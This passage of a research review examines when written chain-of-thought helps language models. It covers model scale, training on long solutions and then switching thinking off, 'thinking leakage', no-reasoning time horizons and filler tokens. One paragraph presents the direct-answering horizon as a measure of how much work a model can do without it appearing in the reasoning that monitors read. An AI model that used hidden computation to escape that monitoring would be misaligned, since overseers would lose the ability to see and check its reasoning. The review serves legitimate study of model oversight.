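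On some harder tasks, thinking again seems to help much only above a certain model size, though that size is not the same as before. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 on spatial questions about images. Thinking lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 58.6 to 54.0 and raised the 9-billion model's slightly, from 49.0 to 51.0. It raised the 27-billion model's from 53.4 to 67.0 and the 35-billion model's from 52.0 to 64.4. *AstroAlertBench* ran five pairs on its astronomical images and lists significant gains, of 7 to 12 points, for the three frontier-scale models. The other two pairs, both smaller Qwen3.5 models, are not on that list.

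Training compute doesn't explain every such case. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025), a paper on turning sentences into formal logic, reports that thinking made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 but added up to 6 points for the 30-billion-parameter one. The larger model uses only 3 billion parameters per token, so by the usual rule of thumb its pre-training took less compute than the smaller model's.

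Thinking may not help with tasks that mostly require recall, such as giving a tumour its standard medical code. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) found that thinking didn't improve Qwen3's accuracy at this task and often lowered it. Thinking also took over 100 times as long, so the researchers tried it on only a tenth of their test questions. Thinking can also hurt performance on spelling tasks. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off when the prompt had one example, and thinking made it worse at recognising palindromes.

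Thinking can help with more than calculation. On *BrainBench*, GPT-5.4 gained 26.7 points from thinking on questions about what people mean in social situations and 20 points on questions whose answer is in plain sight, but it lost points in several other categories of common sense.

### Training on long reasoning, then switching it off

A model may be able to learn from long chains of thought and then solve problems without producing them. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference*, trained Qwen3 models on 100,000 mathematics problems with long written solutions, then tested them with thinking off. In the percentage scores below, "before" and "after" are the results with thinking off before and after this training, and "on" is the original model's result with thinking on.

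| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | GSM8K, on | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2024, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 88.1 | 92.4 | 93.7 | 43.3 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| 8 billion | 89.9 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 50.0 | 76.6 | 80.0 |
| 14 billion | 92.1 | 94.4 | 94.6 | 56.6 | 86.6 | 90.0 |

After training, the remaining difference on GSM8K was 1.3 points for the 4-billion model and 0.2 for the 14-billion model. On AIME it fell from 10.0 points to 3.4. Wu and colleagues also trained a 32-billion model and report that the difference keeps narrowing up to that size on all four of their mathematics benchmarks. They conclude that a model can reason internally without writing the steps, and that larger models are better at it.

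At least for hard problems, the lengths of the answers contradict the first half of that conclusion and give little sign of silent reasoning. On AIME, training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's output from about 3,800 tokens to 9,100, and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 3,200 to 10,300. The "thought-free" answers were 60% to 78% as long as the ones with thinking. When Wu and colleagues mixed ordinary short answers into the 8-billion-parameter model's training data, its AIME answers shrank from 7,961 tokens to 1,642 and its score dropped from 76.6% to 43.3%, below its score before any training.

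The AIME scores also count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts gets it right. When scores were averaged over attempts, the smaller models fell much further behind their thinking mode. The test has 30 problems, so a difference of 3.4 points is one problem.

GSM8K offers better support. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 3.1 points there while its answers stayed at about 240 tokens, which is still enough text for a worked solution to a grade-school problem. Training apparently improved the short steps, but this doesn't show that the model could solve the problems without them.

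Zhu and colleagues offer a rival explanation for gains of this kind. They trained Qwen3 with reinforcement learning while thinking was off. The 8-billion model's accuracy on AIME rose from 17% to 43%, and its answers grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200. Words and phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" became ten times as common. They suspected that the model was slipping back into its thinking mode, which they call thinking leakage, and tested this by intervening in the model itself:

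1. They took the change that training had made to the weights and exaggerated it. Accuracy rose as high as 72%, but never above the 74% that the original model reached with thinking on. With the change tripled, about half the answers contained the marker that ends a thinking section, although no such section was open.
2. They found a small part of the model's internal activity that differs between the two modes, and reset it to the untrained model's values while the trained model was writing. This removed 75% of the improvement.

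So most of that model's gain came from reasoning it could already do in the other mode. That experiment used reinforcement learning, whereas Wu and colleagues trained on written solutions, so the explanation may not fully apply to their results. It does fit their long AIME answers. Leakage was also strongest in the largest of the three models that Zhu and colleagues trained, so a difference that narrows with size could narrow partly because larger models revert to thinking more readily.

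### Answers with no reasoning tokens

*Think Fast*, a June 2026 study, covers 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and 43 benchmarks. The models had to answer without any reasoning tokens.

The study reports its results on two scales. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The reasoning-token horizon replaces human time with the number of tokens that OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini uses on the task. GPT-5.5 has a time horizon of about 3 minutes and a reasoning-token horizon of about 1,500, so without written reasoning it has an even chance of answering a question on which o3-mini would typically use 1,500 tokens.

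The time horizon has doubled about every 373 days, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691. If the trend continues, the horizon will grow from 3 minutes to an hour in about four and a half years, with a range of about two to eight years across that interval. For people who monitor models by reading their chains of thought, the horizon is a rough measure of how much work a model can do that doesn't appear in the text.

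The study also compares these horizons with those of models that are allowed to reason, which have grown faster. Dividing one horizon by the other wouldn't isolate the value of written reasoning, because the two were measured on different sets of tasks and the ratio would also reflect that difference. A task that takes a person three minutes might be looking up a fact that a model has memorized, or doing a long multiplication that the model can't do without writing out the steps.

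A model that can't write out its reasoning can still gain some computation from a longer prompt. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition problems immediately. It got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt also contained meaningless filler, such as a row of numbers. The difference is far too large to be chance. Models released before 2024 had shown no such benefit, and a row of dots did not help LaMDA in 2022. Newer models can apparently do some useful computation while they process text that contains no intermediate results, though the six-point gain is small compared with what written reasoning steps add in mathematics.

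### Absorbed steps and harder tasks

One reading of the evidence is that larger models do internally the steps that smaller models have to write down. The other is that written steps remain necessary because people keep giving models harder tasks. The evidence fits both readings if the gain from written steps can shrink with scale on some tasks and grow on others.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model's time horizon is 3 minutes when it answers directly and 60 minutes when it reasons, and a year later the horizons are 6 and 240 minutes. Suppose also that its chance of success at a task is h/(h + t), where h is the horizon and t is the time the task takes a person. It then succeeds half the time when t equals h.

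| Task | Year | Direct answering (%) | With reasoning (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | First | 33 | 91 | 58 |
| 6 minutes | Second | 50 | 98 | 48 |
| 2 hours | First | 2 | 33 | 31 |
| 2 hours | Second | 5 | 67 | 62 |

In the same model over the same year, reasoning became less valuable on the short task and twice as valuable on the long one. Much the same happens as Qwen3 increases in size, with reasoning becoming less valuable on exam questions and more valuable on competition problems.

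The evidence for absorption is good but limited. GPT-5.5 directly answers questions that earlier models had to work through, and the largest Qwen3 needs long reasoning less on science questions, which a ceiling effect can't explain. But a direct-answering horizon of 3 minutes is short. Every Qwen3 model scored below 25% on AIME 2025 even with short written steps, and the gains that Wu and colleagues got on AIME 2024 came with answers more than twice as long. Xin found that larger models follow their written steps more reliably in a long tracking task, which also suggests that the steps still matter. Nothing measured so far suggests that models are close to doing without them on tasks well beyond the direct-answering horizon.
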